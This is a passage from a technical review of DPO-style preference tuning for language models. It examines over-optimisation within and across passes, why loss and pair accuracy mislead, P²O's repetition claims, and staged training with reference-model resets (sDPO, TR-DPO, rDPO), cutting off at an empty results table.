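### Decline within the first pass

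A model can get worse even if it is trained on each preference pair only once. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries. They used DPO, IPO and a third method called SLiC, each with seven values of β, and saved several versions of each model during a single pass through the data. They used GPT-4 to compare each version's summaries with those in the dataset.

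With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model increased. Runs with a small β, which let the model move furthest from the reference, often did best after about 25% of the data and then got worse. Because the experimenters tested only a few versions of the model per run, the true peak could be somewhat earlier or later.

The smallest model moved furthest from the reference model and began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest was less affected. IPO generally kept the KL divergence lower than the other methods did at the same β, and the largest model declined little or not at all when trained with IPO. These results from actual language models support the theoretical case for a finite target, although only on summaries. The researchers report similar over-optimisation with a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, and with Anthropic's dialogue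 data.

The curve had the same form as one that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning with a reward model. With $d$ again the square root of the KL divergence,

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma\log d)$$

where $R$ is now the win rate instead of the gold reward, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\gamma - 1$. It had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the evidence supports a hump more than this particular formula.

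Longer answers explain part of the decline. DPO exaggerates any preference for length in the data, and length accounted for more of the implicit reward in small models or when β was large. But penalising length in the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not eliminate over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Repetition can't have caused this decline, since the model had seen each pair at most once. More likely, the model had shifted towards kinds of answers that the pairs barely cover. A second pass shifts it further, so comparing only one pass with two can't show whether the model memorised the pairs or drifted too far. Training a control model for the same number of steps on new pairs would separate the two causes.

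### Why the usual measures disagree

Held-out loss, pair accuracy and the quality of new answers do not always get worse together, as the supervised stage of InstructGPT showed. Rafailov and colleagues found something similar in preference tuning. For DPO and SLiC, pair accuracy had little or no relation to win rate. For IPO, the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both, and the relation disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss was no better at predicting win rate.

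*Preference learning made easy* (2025) explains why loss can mislead even without overfitting. The DPO loss measures how well a model predicts which of two given answers is preferred, while win rate depends on the answers the model writes. The paper constructs small examples with known preferences in which one model has both a lower DPO loss and a lower win rate than another, so a developer who always kept the version with the lower loss would sometimes keep the worse one.

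An experiment in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) shows accuracy and win rate moving in opposite directions as training reuses the same pairs. The researchers took 7,500 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and had a language model judge which of two pairs showed the stronger preference. These second-order judgments set the margin that a variant of DPO should aim for. The number of judgments ranged from 7,500 to 120,000, all based on the same pairs. For Llama-3.2-3B, the results of one way of choosing the judgments were:

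| Second-order judgments | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Win rate over plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 67% | 55% |
| 15,000 | 67% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 65% | 77% |
| 60,000 | 64% | 75% |
| 120,000 | 63% | 69% |

The answers were best at 30,000 judgments, and even at 120,000 they were better than at 15,000, although the researchers would have stopped at 15,000 or earlier if they had gone by pair accuracy. This does not isolate the effect of repetition, because every judgment adds some information and a larger set also means more training steps. When the researchers sampled the judgments at random, accuracy stayed between 65% and 67% while the win rate rose from 57% to 77% and then fell to 72%.

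The reports of early overfitting are therefore compatible. The InstructGPT finding concerns a reward model, which is used only to score answers, so performing worse on held-out comparisons makes it less useful. A DPO model is used to write answers, and its ability to rank them can decline while its writing improves, or the reverse.

### One pass compared with two

The same paper contains a direct comparison of one pass and two. The new method trained on twice as many items as ordinary DPO, so the researchers checked whether ordinary DPO would catch up with twice as much training. They tuned Llama-3.2-3B on all of UltraFeedback, about 60,000 pairs, for one pass and for two. They also did this with three variants that ask for a minimum margin on each pair. RewardBench is a separate set of comparisons for testing reward models, and a reward model trained on UltraFeedback judged the win rates:

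| Method | Held-out accuracy, 1 / 2 passes | RewardBench, 1 / 2 passes | Win rate over plain DPO, 1 / 2 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.15 / 68.36 | 75.46 / 73.33 | – |
| Same margin for every pair | 71.18 / 68.66 | 75.78 / 73.53 | 54.9 / 57.6 |
| Margin from the original ratings | 71.85 / 69.67 | 77.45 / 75.75 | 61.3 / 56.1 |
| Margin from the ratings, rescaled | 72.05 / 70.03 | 77.13 / 75.21 | 53.7 / 59.5 |

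The second pass lowered both ranking scores for all four methods. Plain DPO reached 64% accuracy when trained on only 7,500 of the pairs, and gained an average of about 2.4 points with each of the three doublings from there to 60,000. The second pass lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points, slightly more than the average gain from a doubling.

After the second pass, the win rates of two variants rose by 2.7 and 5.8 points, while that of the third, which had been the best after one pass, fell by 5.2. Plain DPO has no win rate because it is the baseline. If the two-pass variants were compared with a two-pass version of plain DPO, their gains could partly reflect a weaker baseline. So the experiment shows that a second pass made the model worse at ranking answers, but it doesn't show how the pass affected the answers that plain DPO wrote.

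*POET* (2025) also used DPO, to train language models that rewrite prompts for image generators. Training used about 60,000 pairs in rounds of 10,000, so the first six rounds went through the dataset once. GPT-4o judged the images. During those six rounds, image quality, aesthetics and agreement with the prompt all improved. In later rounds, agreement continued to improve, but quality, aesthetics and the average win rate fell.

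The peak at exactly one pass is consistent with repetition doing harm, and the paper concludes that one pass was enough. But the later rounds also moved the models further from their starting point, and nobody tested a seventh round with new pairs. In the experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, the summaries became worse well before any data was repeated, so the peak at one pass could be a coincidence.

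Researchers still use two passes for small datasets. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained its standard 1-billion-parameter DPO model for two passes over 6,766 comparisons, or 104 updates in total. A single pass over UltraFeedback with the same batch size takes about 470 updates. With so few updates per pass on the smaller dataset, the model may need a second pass just to learn the preferences in the data.

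### Do several passes work like more data?

*Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) claims a much larger benefit from repetition, arguing that training K times on a batch of B pairs raises the effective sample size from B to KB, as long as a limit keeps each update small.

Their method, P²O, borrows this limit from PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that RLHF most often uses. P²O stores a copy of the model before each batch, then takes K steps on the same pairs. At each step it divides an answer's current probability by its probability under the stored copy. This ratio, clipped to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, multiplies the answer's implicit reward in the DPO margin. With ε at 0.15, a 100-token answer reaches the upper limit once its tokens have become on average 0.14% more likely. A separate KL penalty restrains movement away from the reference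 model.

The central formula describes how much the gradient varies by chance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_K \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_1}{K} + K\varepsilon^2\sigma_A^2$$

$\mathrm{Var}_1$ is the variance with one step per batch, and $\sigma_A^2$ measures how much the squared margins differ between pairs. The first term implies that three steps on the same pairs remove two thirds of the sampling noise, just as tripling the number of pairs would. Clipping adds the second term.

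The first term holds only if the K gradients are independent, and the proof assumes that they approximately are when ε is small. But a small ε keeps the model almost unchanged, so successive gradients on the same pairs will be nearly identical. If any two of them have correlation $c$, the variance of their average is

$$\mathrm{Var}_1\,\frac{1+(K-1)c}{K}$$

With K = 3 and no correlation, the variance falls to a third of its original value. With a correlation of 0.9, it falls only to 93%. The limit meant to make repetition safe also removes most of its supposed statistical benefit. Similarly, a pollster who counts each of 1,000 questionnaires three times doesn't get the precision of 3,000 respondents.

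Repetition can still help if one step per batch leaves the model undertrained, because more steps let it learn more of what the pairs contain. But extra steps can't correct a wrong label or supply a missing kind of prompt. For example, Gao and colleagues' reward models improved with new comparisons but barely improved with extra passes over the same ones.

The P²O experiments do not separate these effects. Liu and colleagues used 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs from each of three datasets, with models of up to 1 billion parameters. For GPT-2 on Anthropic's dialogue data, accuracy was 51% with one step per batch (K = 1), close to chance, and 56% with three (K = 3). Training took two passes through the data in batches of eight, which makes 100 steps at K = 1 and 300 at K = 3, so the improvement could come from more training. A test of the claim would compare three steps per batch on 400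 pairs with one step per batch on 1,200 different pairs.

A 5-point gap is also small for a test on 100 pairs, where a single accuracy figure has a standard error of about 5 points. The paper gives P²O's accuracy with this model and dataset as 62% in one table and 54.7% in another. Liu and colleagues' results also contradict their claim that P²O and a related method of theirs consistently take the top two places. On a reasoning dataset, P²O scored 63% with the medium-sized model and 73% with the largest, while plain DPO scored 77% and 80%. On UltraFeedback, all the methods scored below 50% with the largest model.

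Clipping made training more stable. Without it, GPT-2's KL divergence reached about 61 and its accuracy fell to 48%, compared with about 0.8 and 56% for the complete method. But even with clipping, accuracy collapsed and the divergence rose above 60 at K = 5, although the paper's theory predicts a best K of about 6.7.

One possible reason is the form of the loss. In PPO, the clipped ratio multiplies a fixed number, so the gradient disappears once the ratio passes the limit, which makes repeated steps safer. In P²O, the ratio multiplies the implicit reward, which changes with the model, so training can still increase the margin through the reward after the ratio is clipped.

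### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest precaution is to train for one pass and save several versions along the way. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as an existing defence against DPO's unbounded margins, and the decline after a quarter of the data shows that stopping at the end of the first pass can be too late. Saving versions only helps if the developer can recognise the best one. Loss and pair accuracy were poor guides in the summarisation experiment, so the developer has to compare the versions' answers to new prompts, which takes more work.

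A larger β limits how far the model moves from the reference model. In the runs by Rafailov and colleagues, β clearly influenced the KL divergence at the end of training, and larger values led to less over-optimisation. Too large a β also prevents useful changes, as the rising half of their curves shows. β slows the model's movement but doesn't fix where it stops, so a developer who adds passes may need to raise β as well.

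Label smoothing does set an endpoint. It treats the chosen answer as preferred with a probability of, say, 90% instead of 100%. The loss on a pair becomes

$$-0.9\log\sigma(m) - 0.1\log\sigma(-m)$$

where $m$ is the implicit reward margin. This is lowest when $\sigma(m) = 0.9$, or $m = \log 9 \approx 2.2$. If the margin grows beyond that point, the gradient pushes it back. The following table compares this endpoint with IPO's:

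| Loss | Margin at the minimum | Gain in log-ratio at β = 0.1 | Gain in log-ratio at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No finite minimum | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| DPO with labels at 99% | 4.6 | 46 | 9.2 |
| DPO with labels at 90% | 2.2 | 22 | 4.4 |
| IPO | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |

IPO is much stricter than ordinary smoothing at the same β, so switching between them without adjusting β also changes how far the model moves. Each uses a single target for all pairs, while iterative data smoothing adapts the labels to the evidence but has to update them after every pass. None of the three methods determines the probability of the chosen answer. Nor does any of them guarantee good answers to new prompts, because a model can drift too far while every training margin is still below its target.

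A developer who can't buy more comparisons may do better by adding information to the existing ones than by training on them again. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) had a language model explain why the chosen answer in each pair was better. They then trained a model both to prefer the chosen answer and to produce the explanation. They report that this method needed as little as a third as many pairs as plain DPO, and that with equal data it raised the win rate against the starting model by 8% to 9%. The explanations add knowledge from the model that wrote them, which a second pass over the same labels can't provide.

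Extra passes make most sense when the first one has clearly left the model undertrained, as may happen with a few hundred or a few thousand pairs. A single pass at a higher learning rate might fix this too, so developers should also test that. With about 60,000 pairs, the UltraFeedback result favours one pass as the default. A developer who tries a second should check the answers the model writes as well as its accuracy on preference pairs.

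## What changes when the dataset is used in stages?

Staged training divides a fixed dataset into chunks and trains on them one after another. In the best-known version, sDPO (stepwise DPO), the reference model also changes at every stage, so sDPO differs from ordinary DPO in more than the order of the pairs. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) proposed the method in *sDPO* as a way to get more out of existing preference data without new answers or labels.

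### The sDPO procedure

1. Compute the fine-tuned model's reward accuracy on each data source, which is the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one.
2. Sort the sources from the highest accuracy to the lowest. Each source becomes one chunk, and the easiest comes first.
3. Run DPO on the first chunk, with the fine-tuned model as both the starting point and the reference model.
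4. Start the next stage from the resulting model, and use a frozen copy of that model as the new reference.
5. Repeat until every chunk has had its turn.

In the main experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a fine-tuned SOLAR model with 10.7 billion parameters on about 12,000 pairs from OpenOrca and then on about 60,000 from a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. The ranking determined only which of the two sources came first and did not sort the pairs within each source.

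The ranking in step 1 presumably uses the model's own log-ratio as the reward, which is positive when the model assigns the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. It can't use DPO's implicit reward, because the implicit margin is zero on every pair before training. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so longer answers tend to get lower values, and a source may look easy partly because its chosen answers are short.

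### The reference model as a lower bound

Kim and colleagues justify the new reference model with the DPO loss, which depends on how far the trained model's log-ratio, $\gamma_\theta$, exceeds the reference model's, $\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The reference model is frozen, so training can lower the loss only by raising $\gamma_\theta$. They conclude that $\gamma_\theta$ ends up above $\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}$ on average, and call the latter a "lower bound". A better-aligned reference model has higher log-ratios, so it sets a stricter bound. In sDPO the bound should rise with each stage, which they liken to a curriculum that moves from easy tasks to hard ones.

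They offer two observations in support. In a preliminary experiment, they tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback with different reference models and averaged each tuned model's scores on four benchmarks. The averages were 68.9 and 68.4 with the usual reference, 67.9 and 68.9 with a 70-billion-parameter reference, and 70.1 and 69.7 with a 7-billion-parameter reference that had already been through DPO. The second observation is that the fine-tuned SOLAR model's mean log-ratio on UltraFeedback rose from −38.60 to −25.10 after the OpenOrca stage, although the model had not yet trained on any UltraFeedback pairs.

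The claim about averages is correct for the training pairs. Because the loss is convex, an average loss below its starting value of 0.693 implies that the average log-ratio has risen above the reference model's. But individual pairs can still fall below it. Suppose that at β = 0.1 training raises one pair's log-ratio by 30 and lowers another's by 10. Their losses are 0.05 and 1.31, which average 0.68, so the average loss has improved even though the second pair's log-ratio fell. For pairs outside the chunk, a lower training loss doesn't guarantee that the log-ratio rises, even on average.

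This matters because the new reference model is useful to the next stage only if it is better on data that it hasn't seen. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model with DPO in two stages, each with a different goal, and reset the reference model in between. They measured the margins against the original model throughout. After the first stage, the results on the goal still to come were:

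| First stage | Measured on | Mean margin | Pairs with a higher log-ratio than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (Anthropic) | Helpfulness | −0.51 | 38.1% |
| Helpfulness (Anthropic) | Harmlessness | −0.36 | 41.1% |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer2) | Coherence | −0.01 | 51.2% |
| Coherence (HelpSteer2) | Verbosity | −0.36 | 45.3% |
| Harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Helpfulness | +0.76 | 51.4% |
| Helpfulness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Harmlessness | +1.32 | 73.5% |
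| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | Honesty | +7.47 | 84.3% |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | Instruction-following | +6.15 | 85.8% |

In four of the eight cases, the first stage lowered the average log-ratio on the second stage's kind of data, although the drop for coherence was negligible. In these cases, the reset made the bound looser. The bound became clearly stricter where the two goals reward similar answers, as the two UltraFeedback goals do. The 13.5-point rise that Kim and colleagues measured fits this second pattern, but it comes from their particular pair of sources rather than from staging itself.

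A bound from the first stage no longer applies in the second, because the second stage's loss contains none of the first stage's pairs. When Bhandari and colleagues trained on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs first, the mean helpfulness margin rose to 0.73, then fell to 0.23 during the harmlessness stage. But with the UltraFeedback goals, the second stage raised the first goal's margins further.

A high log-ratio can also be a sign of overfitting. After the second sDPO stage, the SOLAR model's mean log-ratio on UltraFeedback was 84.35, and Kim and colleagues suspect overfitting because the model had already trained on those pairs. They use this result to warn against adopting public models as references when their training data is unknown. The possibility of overfitting also means that a rising $\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}$ isn't enough on its own to show that a reference model is better aligned.

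### What the reset does to the gradient

In sDPO, the starting model and the reference model change together, so each stage begins exactly at its own bound, with a margin of zero on every pair. A model trained on the same OpenOrca pairs in an ordinary run would have the same log-ratios at that point, but the two runs differ in how strongly training pushes the model from there.

The gradient from each pair is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. Take a pair in the second chunk, and suppose that training on the first chunk has already raised its log-ratio by 10. With the old reference model and β = 0.1, its margin is 1 and its gradient weight is $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$. After the reset, its margin is 0 and its weight is 0.50. The same calculation for other pairs gives:

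| Change in log-ratio during earlier stages | Weight with the old reference | Weight after the reset |
|---|---|---|
| +30 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| +10 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −10 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Resetting the reference model nearly doubles the weight of a pair that earlier training had moved by 10 in the right direction (+10), and it lowers the weight of pairs that had moved in the wrong direction. With the old reference model, a pair at −10 counts 2.7 times as much as a pair at +10. After the reset, they count equally. This helps if the pair at −10 has a wrong label, but hurts if the label is right and the model has become worse at that kind of question.

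Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, consider equal weights a waste of data. Their method first trains a model in the usual way, then uses it as the reference for a second run that starts from the original model. Pairs begin the second run with a weight above 0.50 if their log-ratio rose in the first run, and below 0.50 if it fell. The second run therefore concentrates on pairs that the model was able to learn in the first.

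Kim and colleagues considered the same combination of an old starting point and a new reference model, but rejected it because the loss at the start of the second stage was much higher. This follows from the loss formula. At β = 0.1, a pair whose log-ratio is 13.5 below the reference model's has a loss of 1.58 instead of 0.69. However, a high initial loss need not lead to a worse model. On AlpacaEval, a Llama chat model with 3 billion parameters scored 39.3 after Pre-DPO and 35.2 after two ordinary passes with the same amount of training. For a model built from the corresponding base version, the scores were 12.5 and 11.0.

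These results suggest that the choice of reference model matters on its own, but they give sDPO only weak support. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues split UltraFeedback into two random halves and tried a reference model trained on each. The AlpacaEval scores were:

| Training pairs | Original model as reference | Reference trained on the same half | Reference trained on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
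| Half A | 11.6 | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Half B | 13.9 | 14.1 | 13.8 |

In sDPO, the reference model has always trained on chunks other than the one currently in use, as in the last column. In that column, the score rose by 1.3 points for one half and fell by 0.1 for the other.

### Staging does not reduce repetition

One pass over each chunk uses every pair once, just as one pass over the whole dataset does. With chunks of 12,000 and 60,000 pairs, both runs use 72,000 pairs and, at the same batch size, make almost the same number of updates. Kim and colleagues also say that starting each stage from the previous result ensures that the final model trains on the same amount of data as with DPO. If sDPO overfits less than a single ordinary pass, the reason can't be that it repeats the data less.

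With several passes, staging also leaves the number of repeats the same but changes their timing. A pair comes back after about 72,000 others in three passes over the whole set, and after about 12,000 in three passes over the smaller chunk. Staging also determines when each source last appears. Ordinary training mixes in OpenOrca pairs until the end, while in the sDPO experiment the last of them appears a sixth of the way through the updates, and the rest of the run can undo what the model learned from them.

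### Several stages act like a smaller β

Replacing the reference model weakens the tie to the original one, and in an idealised case the size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Assume that every chunk implies the same reward $r$ for every answer, and that each stage reaches the exact optimum for its reference model. Starting from the original model $\pi_0$, the first stage gives

$$\pi_1(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_1(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

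The second stage has $\pi_1$ as its reference model, so it multiplies by the same exponential again:

$$\pi_2(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_2(x)}\,\pi_1(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{2\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The factors $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ depend only on the prompt and don't affect the comparison between answers. After $T$ stages,

$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big) = \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta/T}\Big)$$

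This is the optimum of a single stage with β/T in place of β. For example, three stages at β = 0.1 have the same optimum as one stage at β ≈ 0.033.

Suppose two answers are equally likely under the original model and their rewards differ by 0.1. Under Bradley–Terry, people prefer the better one only 52.5% of the time. At β = 0.1, one stage raises its probability from 50% to 73%, two stages raise it to 88%, and five raise it to 99.3%, because each stage applies the same slight preference again.

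*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats the choice of reference model as a way to set the strength of regularisation. The paper explains that with a fixed reference, training always searches for the best model near the original. If the reference changes every round, the model can move only a limited distance in each round, but there is no limit on how far it can eventually move from the original.

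In the ideal case, if the reference model stayed fixed, every stage would end at $\pi_1$, so dividing the data would change nothing. And if the chunks implied different rewards, $\pi_T$ would depend on the sum of those rewards, which is the same in any order. An easy-to-hard curriculum can therefore help only because real training is inexact.

### Where real training departs from the ideal

No real run meets these assumptions, because a chunk covers only some kinds of prompt, its labels contain errors, and one pass stops far short of the optimum. In practice, order makes a difference. In the experiment by Bhandari and colleagues, the final margin on coherence pairs was 1.02 when coherence came second and 0.72 when it came first, though each order had only one run.

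Staging is also likely to weaken regularisation less than β/T implies when the total amount of training stays the same. Suppose all pairs are alike and each small update raises every margin in proportion to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. A run that reaches a margin of 1.31 with a fixed reference model would reach 1.58, measured against the original model, if the reference changed halfway. The reset moves the model 21% further, while the ideal calculation for two stages gives twice the distance.

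Lowering β only approximates a reset, because β also multiplies the whole gradient. With the old reference and β = 0.1, the product of β and the weight is 0.027 for the pair at +10. Resetting the reference raises it to 0.050, while halving β lowers it to 0.019. Common optimisers rescale gradients, which removes part of this difference.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tested resetting the reference model without dividing or sorting the data. In one version of their method, TR-DPO, the current model replaces the reference after a fixed number of steps. They suspect that ordinary DPO gets stuck because the loss curve flattens as margins grow, so training can hardly reverse a drop in the probability of the dataset's answers once it has started. The curvature contains the factor $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, which is 0.25 at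 a margin $m$ of 0 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. A reset returns the margin to 0 and the factor to 0.25.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared TR-DPO with ordinary DPO at several values of β, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model and Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 rated the models' answers to 150 provocative prompts. Among models with the same high KL divergence from the original model, those trained with TR-DPO got better ratings than those trained with ordinary DPO. They conclude that lowering β alone is not enough to match the resets. The test is small, but it suggests that a reset affects which changes training makes to the model, as well as how far the model can move from the original.

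Theory from reinforcement learning supports the idea that how training reaches $\pi_T$ matters. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, derive the same formula for $\pi_T$ and analyze how long training takes to reach it. If the reference model stays fixed, the trained model can improve much only if the penalty is weak. They construct a case where, under a weak penalty, the average reward rises but the best answer becomes so unlikely that training almost stops. If the reference model is reset regularly, a strong penalty keeps each stage short and safe, and the improvements add up across stages.

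Their guarantee requires each stage to end very close to its optimum. If the original model needs six tries on average to produce a best answer and training has two stages, the KL divergence from each stage's optimum may be at most about 0.0004. This condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, but errors do accumulate over the stages. The theory also covers models that write new answers during training and receive their true rewards, whereas sDPO uses fixed answers. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* that extra passes over stored answers can't supply good answers that the dataset lacks, while sampling from the updated model can. Resetting the reference model in sDPO doesn't supply new answers either.

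### What a fair comparison has to separate

A staged run can differ from an ordinary one in four ways at once:

- **Data order.** The model sees the sources one after another instead of mixed, and the last source has the final influence.
- **Reference model.** The reset changes the gradient weight of each pair.
- **Effective β.** Repeated resets let the model move further from the original at the same nominal β.
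- **Optimiser and learning rate.** A new stage usually clears the optimiser's running averages and restarts the learning-rate schedule.

The last difference is in the learning rate schedule. In each stage that Bhandari and colleagues ran on Anthropic's data, the learning rate rose during the first tenth of about 281 updates and then fell along a cosine curve, which normally ends near zero. With two such stages, the learning rate is therefore near zero halfway through training. In a single run of 562 updates with the same schedule, it would still be about 59% of its peak at that point.

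The following runs, all with the same pairs and one pass, would separate the causes:

| Run | Order | Reference model | Optimiser and learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Ordinary DPO | Mixed | Original | One schedule |
| B. Sorted | Easy sources first | Original | One schedule |
| C. Sorted, with restarts | Easy sources first | Original | Restart at each chunk |
| D. sDPO | Easy sources first | Reset at each chunk | Restart at each chunk |
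| E. Random chunks | Mixed | Reset at each chunk | Restart at each chunk |

Comparing A with B shows the effect of order, B with C the effect of the restarts, and C with D the effect of the new reference model. Comparing D with E shows whether sorting still matters when the restarts and the new reference model are in place.

Each run also needs its own search for the best β, since a shared value could favour one reference model over another. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model, Pan and colleagues found that ordinary DPO worked best at β = 0.005 and Pre-DPO at 0.2. If an ordinary DPO run with a smaller β matches sDPO in both win rate and KL divergence from the original model, weaker regularisation is enough to explain the gain.

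## Does training in stages give a better model or less overfitting?

Staged training has scored higher than ordinary DPO in several experiments, but nobody has shown that it reduces overfitting. None of these studies compared how well each method does on its training pairs and on held-out pairs, which is the comparison needed to show this. The higher scores also have several possible causes. In the original sDPO experiment, dividing the data at random brought no gain.

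### The sDPO results

Kim and colleagues tuned the same SOLAR model in three ways. They used ordinary DPO on all the pairs at once, sDPO on OpenOrca and then UltraFeedback, and a version of sDPO that divided the pairs at random. They tested the models on ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a text), MMLU and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions):

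| Training | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 67.32 | 85.96 | 65.95 | 58.80 | 69.51 |
| Ordinary DPO | 69.62 | 87.16 | 66.00 | 67.90 | 72.67 |
| sDPO, random split | 69.20 | 87.27 | 65.96 | 67.81 | 72.56 |
| sDPO, easier source first | 71.33 | 88.08 | 65.39 | 72.45 | 74.31 |

Ordinary DPO raised the average score by 3.16 points and sDPO raised it by 4.80, about 50% more. Most of the difference came from TruthfulQA. On the other three benchmarks, sDPO's average lead was only 0.67 points, and it did slightly worse than ordinary DPO on MMLU.

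All four benchmarks compare the probabilities that a model gives to ready-made answers, so they don't test what it writes. Kim and colleagues therefore added two tests in which the model writes its own answers. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, the score was 60.48 before DPO, 61.02 after ordinary DPO and 68.83 after sDPO. On MT-Bench, where a judge model grades answers out of 10, the scores in the same order were 7.14, 7.35 and 7.43.

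The EQ-Bench result is the largest improvement in the paper, but part of the gain could come from the model formatting its answers more reliably, since the test accepts only answers in a fixed template that a program can read. The MT-Bench difference of 0.08 is too small to mean much on about 160 answers. Kim and colleagues give neither score for the random split, so we can't tell whether the order of the sources mattered for written answers. They also report no repeated runs.

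### Order, source or chance

The random split scored within 0.42 points of ordinary DPO on every benchmark, even though it also trained in stages and replaced the reference model between them. Those two features together were therefore not enough to raise the scores. This also counts against weaker regularisation as the whole explanation. Replacing the reference model loosens the tie to the original model whether or not the data is sorted, so the random split should have benefited too.

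With only two sources, training on easier pairs first meant training on OpenOrca first and UltraFeedback last, so the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of source. A run in the reverse order would have helped, as would a run in the same order that kept the original reference model throughout.

The source explanation is somewhat plausible because truthfulness is one of the four qualities that GPT-4 scored in UltraFeedback, and sDPO gained most on TruthfulQA. But UltraFeedback also supplied five sixths of the pairs in the ordinary run, so it isn't obvious why training on the other sixth first should add 4.55 points on TruthfulQA. With one run of each kind, chance could also explain some of the gain.

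### Did sDPO overfit less?

The paper's only evidence on overfitting is the mean log-ratio on the UltraFeedback pairs, which rose from −38.60 to −25.10 in the first stage and to 84.35 in the second. Kim and colleagues suspect that the last figure, which comes from sDPO's own final model, shows overfitting.

The second stage raised the log-ratio by 109 on average. At β = 0.1, a pair with that change has a margin of 10.9 and a gradient weight of about 0.00002. Training had continued far past the point where it had much effect on the loss for such a pair.

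This doesn't show whether sDPO overfits more or less than ordinary DPO, because the paper gives no matching figure for the ordinary model. A high log-ratio on training pairs also doesn't prove overfitting on its own. If UltraFeedback pairs that the model had never seen also reached about 80, the model would have learned a preference that carries over, but if they had stayed near −25, it would have fitted only the training pairs. Kim and colleagues don't claim that sDPO reduces overfitting. They argue for sDPO by citing better reference models and higher benchmark scores.

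### Three stages for a visual model

No direct replication of sDPO from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist. In the closest study on a recent model, *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues at Huawei (2026) tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answers questions about images. The model wrote 32 answers to each question, so the data were on-policy. A judge scored the answers against a checklist made for that question, and the team turned the scores into preference pairs. They then trained on the pairs in three successive splits, updating the reference model along the way. They call the whole method rDPO.

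To test the stages, they also trained on all the pairs in a single stage. The model was supposed to give concise answers, and simply instructing it to do so had lowered its scores:

| Model | Perception | Understanding | Knowledge | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 56.26 | 74.10 | 71.94 | 51.53 | 59.48 |
| Before DPO, told to be concise | 55.67 | 68.57 | 61.02 | 42.86 | 52.36 |
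| DPO in one stage | 63.02 | 75.73 | 71.27 | 48.62 | 59.27 |
| DPO in three stages | 62.82 | 77.00 | 71.27 | 51.62 | 61.01 |

DPO raised the concise model's score by 6.91 points when done in a single stage and by 8.65 points when done in three. With three stages, reasoning scored 3 points higher than with one, while perception scored slightly lower. The reported averages imply that reasoning makes up about half of the benchmark, so its rise accounts for nearly nine tenths of the 1.74-point difference.

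This result seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' result for a random split. Yu and colleagues don't mention sorting by difficulty, so if their splits were arbitrary, staging helped without an easy-to-hard order. One difference is that they used β = 0.5, which strongly penalises moving away from the reference model. Resetting the reference loosens that penalty, so it may help more at this value. In the idealised calculation, three stages at β = 0.5 have the same optimum as one stage at about 0.17. Yu and colleagues varied β and found 0.5 best, but their comparison of one stage with three did not include a single-stage run at a smaller β.

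Yu and colleagues used a constant learning rate, so the staged run's gain can't come from a learning-rate schedule that restarts at each split. However, they didn't run three splits with a fixed reference model or try a second way of dividing the pairs. They used the company's own benchmark and report no repeated runs for this comparison. They also don't report accuracy on held-out pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether training in stages reduces overfitting.

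### Updating the reference model without dividing the data

TR-DPO changes the reference model during an otherwise ordinary pass over mixed data. Besides resets after a fixed number of steps (hard updates), Gorbatovski and colleagues tried soft updates, which move the reference's weights part of the way towards the current model's after every step. They tuned two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on UltraFeedback prompts for one pass, and got these scores:

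| Starting model | Test | Ordinary DPO | Hard update every 32 steps | Soft update, 80% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
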